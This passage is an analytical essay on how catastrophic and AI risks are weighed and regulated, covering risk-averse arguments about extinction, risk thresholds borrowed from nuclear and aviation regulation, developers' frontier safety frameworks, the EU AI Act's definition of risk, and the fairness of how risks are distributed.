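| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 7 million |

A long happy future is 100 times as likely as a long miserable one, so by expected value the future is well worth having. A donation that reduced the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would add about a billion expected years of happy life. But risk-averse weights count the miserable future almost five times as much as the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so a risk-averse person should prefer to hasten extinction.

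This attitude to risk is not extreme. Someone who has it would accept a guaranteed 36 new species on a birdwatching trip in place of a 50% chance of seeing 100. Pettigrew also argues that even people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously for others. If three of eight roped climbers would rather turn back than risk a fall, Pettigrew thinks their leader should turn back, although the other five would go on. Mogensen (2024) traces the underlying idea to Buchak, who proposed that people should by default avoid risk when their decisions mainly affect future generations.

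Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction and expects many readers to conclude that one of the longtermists' assumptions is wrong. According to Pettigrew, Buchak reached a different conclusion, arguing that spending on extinction risk should come before spending on people's health today, but that improving health should come before trying to make the distant future wonderful.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, make three replies. They doubt that people should adopt the risk attitudes of those they affect. They think the climbers' leader should turn back simply to avoid exposing people to serious harm without their consent. They also point out that present choices affect which people will exist and how those people feel about risk. Suppose a couple can have either a cautious child, who would face a gamble between a very good life and a very bad one, or a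 bold child, whose life would certainly be satisfactory. The cautious child's attitude favors the certain life and the bold child's favors the gamble, so by the attitude of whichever child they have, the couple should have made the other choice.

Their last reply is the most persuasive. Even if avoiding a miserable future matters most, hastening extinction is a poor way to do it. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to replace some chance of misery with an equal chance of a good future than with an equal chance of extinction. Working against permanent dictatorship would do this directly, and might also help people alive today. Extinction is also unlikely to be voluntary, and the violent ways of causing it, such as building biological weapons, could produce a miserable future instead.

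The result also depends heavily on the probabilities. If the miserable future had a 1 in 100 million chance instead of 1 in 10 million, the same risk-averse person should go back to preventing extinction, and nobody can tell those two probabilities apart. Pettigrew's argument therefore gives little guidance on what to do, but it shows that ranking extinction above other harms requires an assumption about how likely a terrible future is, as well as how long a good one might last.

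### The charge that the ranking sidelines present harms

Some critics worry more about the ranking's effect on public debate than about its premises. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the leading approach to existential risk depends on contested moral assumptions, and that a small group of researchers should not decide for everyone which dangers matter. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who had earlier criticised Bostrom's grid, argue that companies racing to build general AI use the language of safety to avoid accountability for harm to marginalised people. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

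Recent versions of the charge are more specific about who loses and who gains. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) lists harms that talk of catastrophe obscures, including strain on power grids and water supplies, the exploitation of workers, and invasive surveillance. It adds that licensing rules justified by catastrophic risk may favour large laboratories, because small developers can't afford to comply. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that governments should prioritise harms they can already observe, such as bias and job losses. As a general rule this goes too far, because governments following it would ignore the risk from System B until it had killed a million people.

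The critics have a point about the ranking. If the expected value of the future has no practical limit, then preventing a present harm to a million people is worth less than lowering the chance of extinction by a tiny amount, and someone can always claim that a project will lower it by that much. But the conflict depends on premises 2 and 4 in their strongest form. Someone persuaded by Thorstad, or by person-affecting views, can treat extinction as a major danger without letting it outweigh everything else. The two kinds of harm may also be connected. In Kasirzadeh's scenario of gradual collapse, surveillance, fake news and unemployment lead to an existential catastrophe.

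Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

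Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. All groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found no such effect, and its difference of 0.11 points was in the opposite direction. A small distraction effect is possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

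Reading five headlines is also mild exposure compared with years of news coverage, and the critics' complaint is mostly about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A person can worry about one risk without worrying less about another, but a regulator with ten inspectors who assigns eight to look for signs of catastrophe has only two left to investigate biased hiring software. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare budgets and staffing before and after governments took up extinction risk, and estimate what governments would have spent otherwise.

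## Setting limits on acceptable AI risk

No regulator can investigate every risk, so regulators in most dangerous industries decide in advance how much risk they will accept. This limit on the probability and severity of harm is called a risk threshold. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These are levels of ability, such as being able to break into a well-defended network without human help, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Capability thresholds are easier to check, but they don't account for how likely harm is.

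### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects risk limits from other industries. Many regulators limit individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk to a member of the public unacceptable if it is above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" if it is below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

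Societal risk limits cover accidents that kill several people at once, and regulators draw them as a line on the risk curve. The Dutch nuclear regulator accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. An accident ten times as deadly must be 100 times rarer, which is stricter than Farmer's line for reactors.

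US aviation regulators want any failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely to have no more than a 1 in a billion chance of happening per flight-hour.

None of these rules was meant for AI, but they are easy to apply to Systems A and B. For ALARP, suppose a regulator values preventing a death at $5 million and calls a cost grossly disproportionate when it exceeds three times the benefit.

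| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| British individual limits | 1 in a million, on the edge of "broadly acceptable" | the same |
| Dutch societal limit | not covered, since the victims die separately | 10 billion times over the limit |
| Aviation limit, per hour the system runs | a death every 876 hours, far over the limit | 1.1 disasters per billion hours, just over the limit |
| ALARP: most the developer must spend to remove the risk | $150 million a year | $150 million a year |

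The individual limits don't distinguish A from B, because every user has the same chance of dying. They also don't depend on the number of users. If A had a billion users at the same risk, it would kill 1,000 people a year and still be on the edge of "broadly acceptable". Someone who used 100 such systems would have a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the level that Britain's regulator considers unacceptable from one plant.

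B would fail the societal limit even without its extra strictness about large accidents. If a disaster ten times as deadly had to be only ten times rarer, B's risk would still be 100,000 times the limit. To meet the Dutch limit, its developer would have to show that the yearly chance of disaster was below 1 in a million billion. A mistake in the developer's argument would be far more likely than that.

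B almost meets the aviation limit because a plane carries a few hundred people, not a million. The result also depends on which event the analyst counts. If each user spends an hour a day with the system and the analyst counts user-hours instead, B meets the limit easily and A exceeds it by a factor of less than three.

Regulators have weaker reasons for choosing these levels than readers might assume from the precise figures. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many use 1 in a million for individuals. Societal limits differ much more. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the accepted yearly chance ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Some regulators looked at the risks people accept when they drive. Maritime regulators took the ratio of deaths to revenue in aviation, which has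 good statistics and an excellent safety record, and applied it to ships. This method would be harder to apply to AI, since many of its benefits, such as scientific discoveries, may not appear in any company's revenue.

### Rules that don't depend on probability

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with hard guarantees against unacceptable events, which apply regardless of probability. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a safety goal that no single failure may cause a death. The invented reactor's emergency cooling would break a similar rule, because both pumps depend on one power supply. Making that supply more reliable would lower the expected loss, but only adding a second supply would satisfy the rule.

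Hard guarantees would suit AI well because they are most useful where probability estimates are least trustworthy, but developers can offer few of them. Engineers know how a valve works because they designed it, but a model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody has a complete plan of its internal workings. Touzet and colleagues call for research into provably safe AI systems. Until such systems exist, guarantees are easier to give about the systems around a model. For example, a bank can make it impossible for a payment agent to send more than €1,000 without a person's approval, however the model behaves.

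### From risk limits to capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues would like to limit AI risk directly but think risk estimates are too unreliable. They recommend that companies choose a risk limit, model the ways an AI's abilities could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit.

Suppose a company decides that a model may add at most $10 million a year to expected losses from ransom attacks on businesses. It estimates that criminals will make 1,000 attempts a year with the model's help and that a successful attack costs $5 million.

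| What the model can do | Added chance of success per attempt | Added expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Explain known security flaws | 1 in 10,000 | $0.5 million |
| Write parts of an attack | 1 in 1,000 | $5 million |
| Carry out a whole attack | 1 in 100 | $50 million |

The company would set its capability threshold at the ability to carry out a whole attack. A model with that ability would need safeguards that stopped at least 80% of the additional successful attacks, to bring the loss down to $10 million.

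The calculation is only as accurate as the estimates. If experts estimated that the last model added between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 to the chance of success, the added loss would be between $5 million and $500 million. At the low end the model would need no safeguards, and at the high end safeguards would have to stop 98% of the added successes.

Developers have published parts of such models. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Meta's framework includes a scenario in which an AI system compromises a well-protected company network from start to finish. It gets into the network, gains higher privileges, moves between machines, finds sensitive data and steals it, for much less than criminals would charge. Meta lists reliably solving complex hacking challenges at a professional's level as an ability that would make this possible. But it gives no probabilities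 for the steps and no range for the damage, so nobody can calculate an expected loss from the scenario. None of the twelve developers in that study published probability or severity scores for its risk models.

Risk limits are useful even as a background tool. A company can measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, so it doesn't accidentally accept ten times more risk from one than from the other. Setting a limit beforehand also makes it harder to declare an estimated risk acceptable after seeing it. Regulators who set a risk limit don't have to prescribe particular safeguards, which could soon be out of date.

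Koessler and colleagues also discuss a simpler trigger, the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies stricter rules to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The amount of computing is easy to measure but a very poor guide to risk, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer inspection.

### What the developers' frameworks contain

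In 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all rely mainly on capability thresholds. None has set a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two are about helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out sabotage that would irreversibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe. The fourth covers AI that could replace all of the company's research staff at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress. For each threshold, the policy calls on developers to make a "strong argument" that the danger is under control, for instance that small groups won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it does not quantify "significantly".

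An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to taking the industry-wide steps by itself. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the world might be less safe. The company also publishes risk reports, which include its reasoning about whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

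Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, uses "critical capability levels" for abilities that could lead to severe harm, and now also "tracked capability levels" for lesser but still significant risks. Google treats a model below these levels as acceptable. It accepts a model above them if it judges that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to "an acceptable level", which is close to circular. Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely people will use the model, and how often similar harm has happened, and admits that some of this is subjective.

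OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds. In May 2026 the company added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets new laws, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Its Astra model has reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which OpenAI describes as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Constantin, the company's new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing. A capability threshold shows only that some stronger safeguard is due, whereas under ALARP a regulator would ask how much risk that 20% removes and whether another 20% would remove much more.

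OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Google also reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards. This can be true of each release and still mislead, because five companies with equally dangerous models could each use the other four to justify releasing their own. The same excuse came up earlier with harms that would have happened anyway. Koessler and colleagues prefer to measure added risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but warn that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. A developer could avoid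 the problem by measuring added risk against a world without any such models.

### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025 SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, rated twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, the Emirati company G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The other seven scored between 8% and 18%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

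One criterion was that a developer should state the risk it will tolerate as severity times probability, and none did. Meta, OpenAI and the start-up Magic each scored 10%, Meta for expressing a hope of quantifying risks and benefits, and the other two for putting rough numbers on severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI defined a limit on the misuse of its models as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but didn't give a probability either. California's law also doesn't state an acceptable probability.

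The scores warrant some caution. SaferAI took its criteria from a risk management framework that some of its own staff had helped write, so a low score partly means that a company doesn't do things SaferAI's way. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third. The raters looked only at what companies had promised in these documents, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. They rated Anthropic's May 2025 version, which the company has since replaced. But the finding about severity and probability doesn't depend on how the raters weighted their criteria, and it still seems to hold for the newer frameworks.

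### Three readings of "combination"

The AI Act writes some of these judgements into law. It bans some AI systems, regulates others as high-risk and mostly leaves the rest alone. It defines risk as a "combination" of the probability and severity of harm, and Gasiola and colleagues consider three ways to read "combination".

Under the expected-risk reading, a regulator compares the expected loss with a limit. This can miss extreme harms, because a harm with a low enough probability counts as a minimal risk however large it is. If the limit were one expected death a year, a system with a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of killing a million people would have an expected loss of 0.1 deaths a year and escape regulation. The regulator could lower the limit to catch it, but would then also have to regulate every system that causes a single death every ten years.

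On the balancing reading, a regulator weighs the expected harm against the value of the system's purpose, then weighs what regulation would achieve against what it would cost companies and officials. This reading explains why the Act bans software that infers employees' emotions at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion may be just as serious, but the purpose is better. If System A were a medical adviser that saved 500 lives a year, its 10 deaths would weigh less than if it were a game.

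On the severity-first reading, a regulator looks at how bad the harm would be and estimates its probability only if the harm is bad enough. This saves work, because probabilities are often the hardest part to estimate. The order also affects which risks get investigated. Suppose the severity cut-off is 100 deaths in one accident and the probability cut-off is 1 in 1,000 a year. A regulator who starts with severity will investigate a risk of accidents that would kill more than 100 people but have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and will drop a risk of more frequent accidents that kill one person each. A regulator who starts with probability will do the opposite.

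Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implicitly combines balancing with a severity-first approach. Its list of high-risk uses contains only uses with severe effects, but a company can argue that its system poses no significant risk. This reading fits the text well, although lists produced by political negotiation may not follow any formula. A severity-first approach also needs some minimum of plausibility, because a regulator who ignored probability would have to take seriously any imagined path from a spreadsheet to a catastrophe.

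### Risk hacking

The ambiguity gives companies more room for risk hacking, because they can interpret both "combination" and the probability in whatever way suits them. With the cut-offs above, A's developer would argue for starting with severity and B's for starting with probability, and neither system would be regulated. Gasiola and colleagues write that the European Commission has not presented a specific method for calculating risk. They suggest that officials could use a sound method of measuring risk in simplifying the Act, which the EU amended in July 2026 to make it easier to apply.

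Companies could also evade a limit by dividing a risk into smaller pieces. American regulators used to limit the risks from a rocket launch's debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same in total. If regulators had let companies define the dangers themselves under the separate limits, a company could have split debris into large and small pieces and claimed 30 in a million for each. A limit therefore has to specify what it covers, over what period and where.

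Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators should check companies' estimates or require outside assessors. A company could also ask different experts about different steps of an attack, so that no single expert can skew the overall estimate towards a convenient answer.

### False precision and hidden limits

Critics worry that numerical limits make guesses look scientific. In the ransom example, the estimated loss ranged from half the limit to 50 times the limit, so a company could pass or fail the same model by choosing its experts. A limit makes this worse because companies benefit from low estimates. The Reactor Safety Study drew a similar criticism, as its reviewers objected less to its probabilities than to how little uncertainty the team had admitted.

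A company that releases a model accepts some risk whether or not it states how much. If it doesn't state a limit, the limit is implicit in its choice of safeguards, so outsiders can't easily examine it and can't tell if the company relaxes it. SaferAI's raters report that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds and that the company's Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. They also report that the final version, published the month after the model's release, left the thresholds out. People could notice the change only because the draft had been specific.

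The case for stating limits seems stronger, because the complaint about false precision is mostly about estimates. A society can decide to accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of some disaster without knowing the actual chance. But a limit is not much use for approving models automatically if nobody can measure the risk, so Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions rather than determine them.

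A company can be "informed" by an estimate and still ignore it. They suggest some consequences short of a ban. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, run more tests or get permission to continue. If the estimate were a range, such as $5 million to $500 million, the company would also have to say in advance which end it will compare with the limit, because once it had a model ready to sell, it would have a strong incentive to pick the lower one.

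## Who bears the loss

A company can keep a system's expected loss below a limit and still put the whole risk on a few people. Suppose an AI system, System C, plans routes for a delivery company's lorries. The company's 10 million customers get cheaper parcels, but nearly all the lorries pass through one district, whose 10,000 residents order few parcels. The lorries kill an average of 10 of these residents a year.

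| | System A | System C |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | 10 deaths | 10 deaths |
| People at risk | 10 million users | 10,000 residents |
| Each one's yearly risk of death | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Each one's risk over 50 years | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 20 |
| Who gains from the system | its users | customers, nearly all of them elsewhere |

A and C have the same expected loss. Their risk curves also do little to distinguish them, because a risk curve gives the chance of each number of deaths regardless of who dies. If the deaths in the district are independent, C kills between 4 and 16 people in about 96% of years, so its curve is close to A's.

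Arrangements like C are common. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney observed in *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that with large projects such as power plants, a small group often bears the risk while a different group gets the benefits.

### The repairman and the factory

Hansson imagines a serious gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. Only one person can repair it, and they would have a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion just after finishing. The managers could instead release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.001 chance of dying. The expected loss is 0.9 deaths from the repair and 10 from the release.

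Hansson accepts that sending the repairman is a fairly safe way to minimise deaths. But he thinks a rational manager could refuse because it would be unfair to one person and infringe that person's rights. This is hard to accept because releasing the gas has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of killing nobody, and sparing the repairman leads to about nine more deaths on average.

Hansson's article for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a closer case, comparing a 0.9 chance of death for one person with a 0.01 chance for each of a hundred people. The expected losses are 0.9 and 1, so under the formula one person must face a 0.9 chance of death to save a tenth of a life on average. Spreading the risk seems quite reasonable here, and if the hundred risks are independent, it also gives a better chance that nobody dies, 37% instead of 10%.

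Hansson's other example is a polluting factory in Sweden, whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the total risk to health. The neighbours bear all the risk and get only a small share of the benefits. Suppose the factory is worth €100 million a year, or €10 to each of 10 million Swedes, and gives each of 4,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of dying. If officials value preventing a death at €5 million, they would count the four expected deaths a year as a €20 million loss and the country as €80 million better off. Each neighbour, however, gains €10 and bears a risk valued at €5,000.

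Economists often defend such projects by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Sweden could pay each neighbour €5,000 a year and keep €80 million, but the result of the calculation is the same whether or not it pays them.

Philosophers call this a failure to respect the separateness of persons. A patient may sensibly accept a painful operation in return for a longer life, because the same person suffers the pain and enjoys the extra years. John Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarians, who judge actions by total well-being, extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society, in which one person suffers and another gains. System A is closer to the operation, because a user who gets €20 of benefit a year from it and bears a risk worth €5 has made a good bargain. Hardly any resident of C's district has made a good bargain.

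Defenders of the sum reply that adding up losses treats people as equals, because a resident's death counts as much as a customer's. This is a good reply when every option costs lives, as in the gas leak, but it is weaker when deaths are weighed against small savings for each customer. If each death is valued at €5 million, saving 10 million customers €10 a year each would offset up to 20 deaths a year in the district.

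### Fair chances and fair results

People may care how a risk is distributed even when nobody profits from it. In *In Defence of Pigou–Dalton for Chances*, Stefánsson (2023) imagines two patients, Annabelle and Beatrice, who will both die without a kidney transplant. The hospital has one kidney, and its doctors could give it to Annabelle outright or toss a coin for it. One patient dies either way, so the expected loss is the same, but Stefánsson thinks the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. The economist Peter Diamond used a similar case in 1967 to argue that how a society chooses matters as well as the result.

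Stefánsson argues that when two people are otherwise alike, it is better to raise the survival chance of the one who is more likely to die. Suppose a mine collapses and traps a miner who will certainly die without a rescue but would have a 98% chance of surviving with one. The same money could instead buy safety equipment that raises the survival chance of each of 100 other miners from 98% to 98.98%. Either option saves 0.98 lives on average. Stefánsson would rescue the trapped miner, although this conclusion needs a further assumption about how to add up many small benefits. By the same reasoning, a government that could prevent one death a year among either A's users or C's residents should protect the residents.

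An obvious objection is that however the coin lands, the result is no better than if the doctors had simply given Annabelle the kidney. Stefánsson answers with an example in which Ann likes risk and Bell dislikes it. One policy gives Ann an even chance of a well-being of 30 or 70 and gives Bell a certain 50. A second policy swaps these prospects, and both women like it less. Yet each policy leaves one person at 50 and the other at 30 or 70, so a planner who looks only at results, and doesn't care which person gets which, must be indifferent between the policies. The example shows that results alone can leave out something important, but the missing thing here is what Ann and Bell want, which is not quite the same as fairness between Annabelle and Beatrice.

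Contractualists think an action is right only if people can justify it to everyone it affects, but they disagree about whether to judge actions by people's chances or by the results. Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that the "ex post" version, which T. M. Scanlon originally defended, compares how people's lives would turn out, while the "ex ante" version compares the prospects each person has beforehand.

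Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante version, imagines a virus that will kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. A second would protect each child completely with probability 0.999 and otherwise fail. If a 1 in 1,000 risk of death is better than a certain limp, every parent would choose the second vaccine, so on the ex ante view nobody can complain about it. But about 1,000 children will die, and on the ex post view each of them has a stronger complaint than any child who would limp after the first vaccine.

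The ex ante view gives a clear reason to think C is worse than A, because A's users have a good prospect and C's residents have a bad one. On the ex post view the two look much alike, since ten people die in both. Zameska discusses a principle along these lines, "Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss", which some people think ex post contractualists should follow.

But the ex ante view has an awkward consequence. Suppose researchers discovered that A was dangerous only to 10,000 of its users, who had a rare allergy. Those users would now face a 1 in 1,000 risk, like C's residents, and A would become much harder to justify, although the same people would die. One could reply that the company can now warn them, which is a good reason to act on the discovery but doesn't explain why A was acceptable before it.

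### Equality against avoiding catastrophes

Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that preferring to spread risk evenly conflicts with wanting to avoid catastrophes. If the expected number of deaths stays the same, someone who prefers equal risks must, other things being equal, prefer an uncertain death toll to one fixed in advance. People who minimise expected deaths are indifferent to both equality and the spread of possible death tolls.

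Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* illustrates the conflict with Ann and Bob, the only two doctors in a remote village. Under one option Ann is certain to die, while under the other each doctor has an independent 50% chance of dying.

| | Ann certain to die | Equal 50% chances |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that neither dies | 0 | 25% |
| Chance that one dies | 100% | 50% |
| Chance that both die | 0 | 25% |

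The second option is fairer to Ann, but it has a one in four chance of leaving the village without a doctor.

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, give a short proof. If people's risks are independent, a person with probability p of dying adds p(1 − p) to the variance, which measures how widely the number of deaths can vary. Moving a small amount of risk d from a person with probability p₁ to a safer one with probability p₂ therefore changes the variance by

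2d(p₁ − p₂ − d)

Shifting risk from one person to a safer one raises the chance that both die, provided their risks are independent and the first person doesn't end up safer than the second. If Ann's risk is 90% and Bob's is 10%, equalising them at 50% raises that chance from 9% to 25%.

Spreading risk over more people barely raises the variance when each person's risk is already small. C's 10,000 independent risks of 1 in 1,000 give a variance of 9.99, and spreading the same expected deaths over 10 million people raises it to just under 10. A regulator could therefore spread C's risk more evenly and be almost as effective at avoiding catastrophe. The conflict between the two goals is serious when a few people face large risks, as the repairman does.

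The effect of equalising people's risks on the chance of catastrophe depends on whether those risks stay independent. Bernard and colleagues take two people with independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, who both die with probability 1/8, and equalise their risks at 3/8 each. The chance that both die falls to zero if the new arrangement ensures that they never die together, and rises to 3/8 if they always do. Users of Systems A and B face equal risks, and B is catastrophic only because its victims die at the same time. Someone who wants both equality and protection from catastrophes should therefore look for ways to make people less likely to die together, for example by having hospitals use different AI models that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

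*Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982) asked people whether the certain loss of one unidentified life among N people was equivalent to an independent 1 in N risk for each of them. Most answers suggested that people cared more about avoiding catastrophes than about equality. But if the victim is equally likely to be anyone, each person's risk is 1 in N in both cases, so the answers show more about how people feel about an uncertain death toll than about fairness.

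### From risks to risk imposition

Throwing a brick off a tall building at somebody is morally different from throwing it without checking whether anyone is below. Hansson doubts that a calculation of probabilities can capture the difference, because it depends partly on what the thrower intended. Hansson sees risks as things people take, run and impose on others, not as things that simply exist. Supporters of nuclear power have often argued that the risk is small, while opponents have objected to the act of risking a disaster at all.

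In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether, if a harm would violate someone's rights, imposing even a slight probability of it does too. If it does, nobody may drive a car in a town where other people live. If it doesn't, someone has to say how high the probability must be before it does. Nozick pointed out that believers in strict rights have no obvious basis for a cut-off such as 1 in a million, because they set no minimum size for a harm that is certain. They think stealing even a pin violates someone's rights. According to Steigleder's *Risk and Rights*, attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights are so far only philosophical sketches.

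A risk that someone freely accepts is different from one that a company imposes, so consent seems a better basis for judging risks. But if every risk needed everyone's actual consent, any resident could stop all the traffic in town, and the drivers could stop the resident from heating a house with coal. Hansson calls the result a society of stalemates.

Some philosophers therefore ask what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. John Harsanyi assumed that they would know how many people occupied each position and would choose the best average. In a country of 10 million people, each of them would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of living in C's district, and so a 1 in a million yearly chance of dying from C, the same as from A. They would consider A and C equally safe. Rawls assumed that they would know no probabilities and would make the worst position as good as possible,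 so they would reject C. The disagreement about C thus becomes a disagreement about how to set up the imaginary choice, which differs from the real one because the residents already know where they live.

Hansson's own proposal starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, then tests a series of rules for when that right should give way. If a risk is acceptable whenever the total benefits outweigh it, C is acceptable. If a risk must benefit the person who bears it, nobody may drive, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's journey. Letting people exchange the same risk helps, because each person may then drive in return for letting others drive. But people also exchange different risks. For example, two people may each live beside a factory that makes a product the other uses.

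A society could have one class that does all the dangerous work and is only just better off than it would be outside society, and another class that lives in safety. Both classes would gain from this arrangement, but it would be plainly unfair. Hansson therefore concludes that a person may be put at risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

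For System C, this means considering the other risks and benefits the residents have, as well as those from the lorries. If they use electricity from a power station that endangers another district, C might be their share of a fair exchange, but not if their own district also has the power station and the waste incinerator. The rule depends heavily on what "equitable" means, and Hansson admits that it needs further detail. Still, it requires the delivery company to show more than that the total risk is small compared with the total benefit. The company must also explain why it may expose these particular people.

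### Exposure as a harm

Suppose a resident of C's district lives to 90 and dies of something unrelated. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argues that exposure to risk is itself a harm, so the delivery company harmed this resident too. On her view, people have an interest in being safe, and someone with a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk is worse off than someone without it, whatever happens later. Stephen Perry argues instead that what matters to people is losing their life or health, and that a person who never loses either has not been harmed merely by being at risk. The counterfactual account of harm seems to favour Perry, unless safety is itself part of well-being.

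If exposure to risk is a harm, an analyst should add it to the expected loss. Suppose a 1 in 1,000 risk counts as a thousandth of a death, even for people who survive. C's total then rises from 10 to about 20, and so does A's. Counting exposure gives the two systems different totals only if the harm grows faster than the probability.

John Oberdiek takes a position between the two. If someone sets a trap in a field, people can no longer cross it safely, even if nobody ever steps on the trap. Imposing a risk can likewise wrong people by taking away safe options, without doing them material damage. In C's district, parents can't safely let their children cycle to school. This explains the survivors' complaint without treating them as partly dead. It works less well for risks that nobody can avoid or notice, like an undetected flaw in a model, because people who don't know about the danger don't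 change what they do. Oberdiek would have to say that they still have fewer safe options.

### Companies that choose risks for the public

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes asking who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. A mountaineer has all three. C's residents are exposed, while the delivery company decides and benefits. With advanced AI, a developer's managers and investors decide and may profit most, while its users benefit and are exposed. Someone who never uses AI may be exposed without benefiting or having a say in the decision.

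Lack of consent is central to a common complaint about the industry. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion piece, objects that companies that praise democracy are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. Requiring literally everyone's consent would lead to Hansson's stalemate. The complaint is stronger as a demand that elected governments decide whether to allow deployment, as they do when they license reactors.

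Saeri and colleagues describe the gap between the people most vulnerable to AI risks and those most responsible for dealing with them as a form of moral hazard, in which people take more risk because others will bear part of the loss. They add that such gaps are normal, because the public always depends on engineers to build safe bridges. But an engineer whose bridge collapses can face a lawsuit or lose a licence, so the comparison depends largely on whether AI developers would be held accountable for losses in a similar way.

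Companies may also have their own losses in mind when they describe risk. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares corporate disclosures with 1,901 AI incidents, includes a disclosure in which a company warns of "reputational harm and increased liability exposure" and mentions "broad effects on society" without saying what they might be. Companies write such documents largely for investors, so the emphasis is natural, but a company's estimate of its own risk is not an estimate of the public's.

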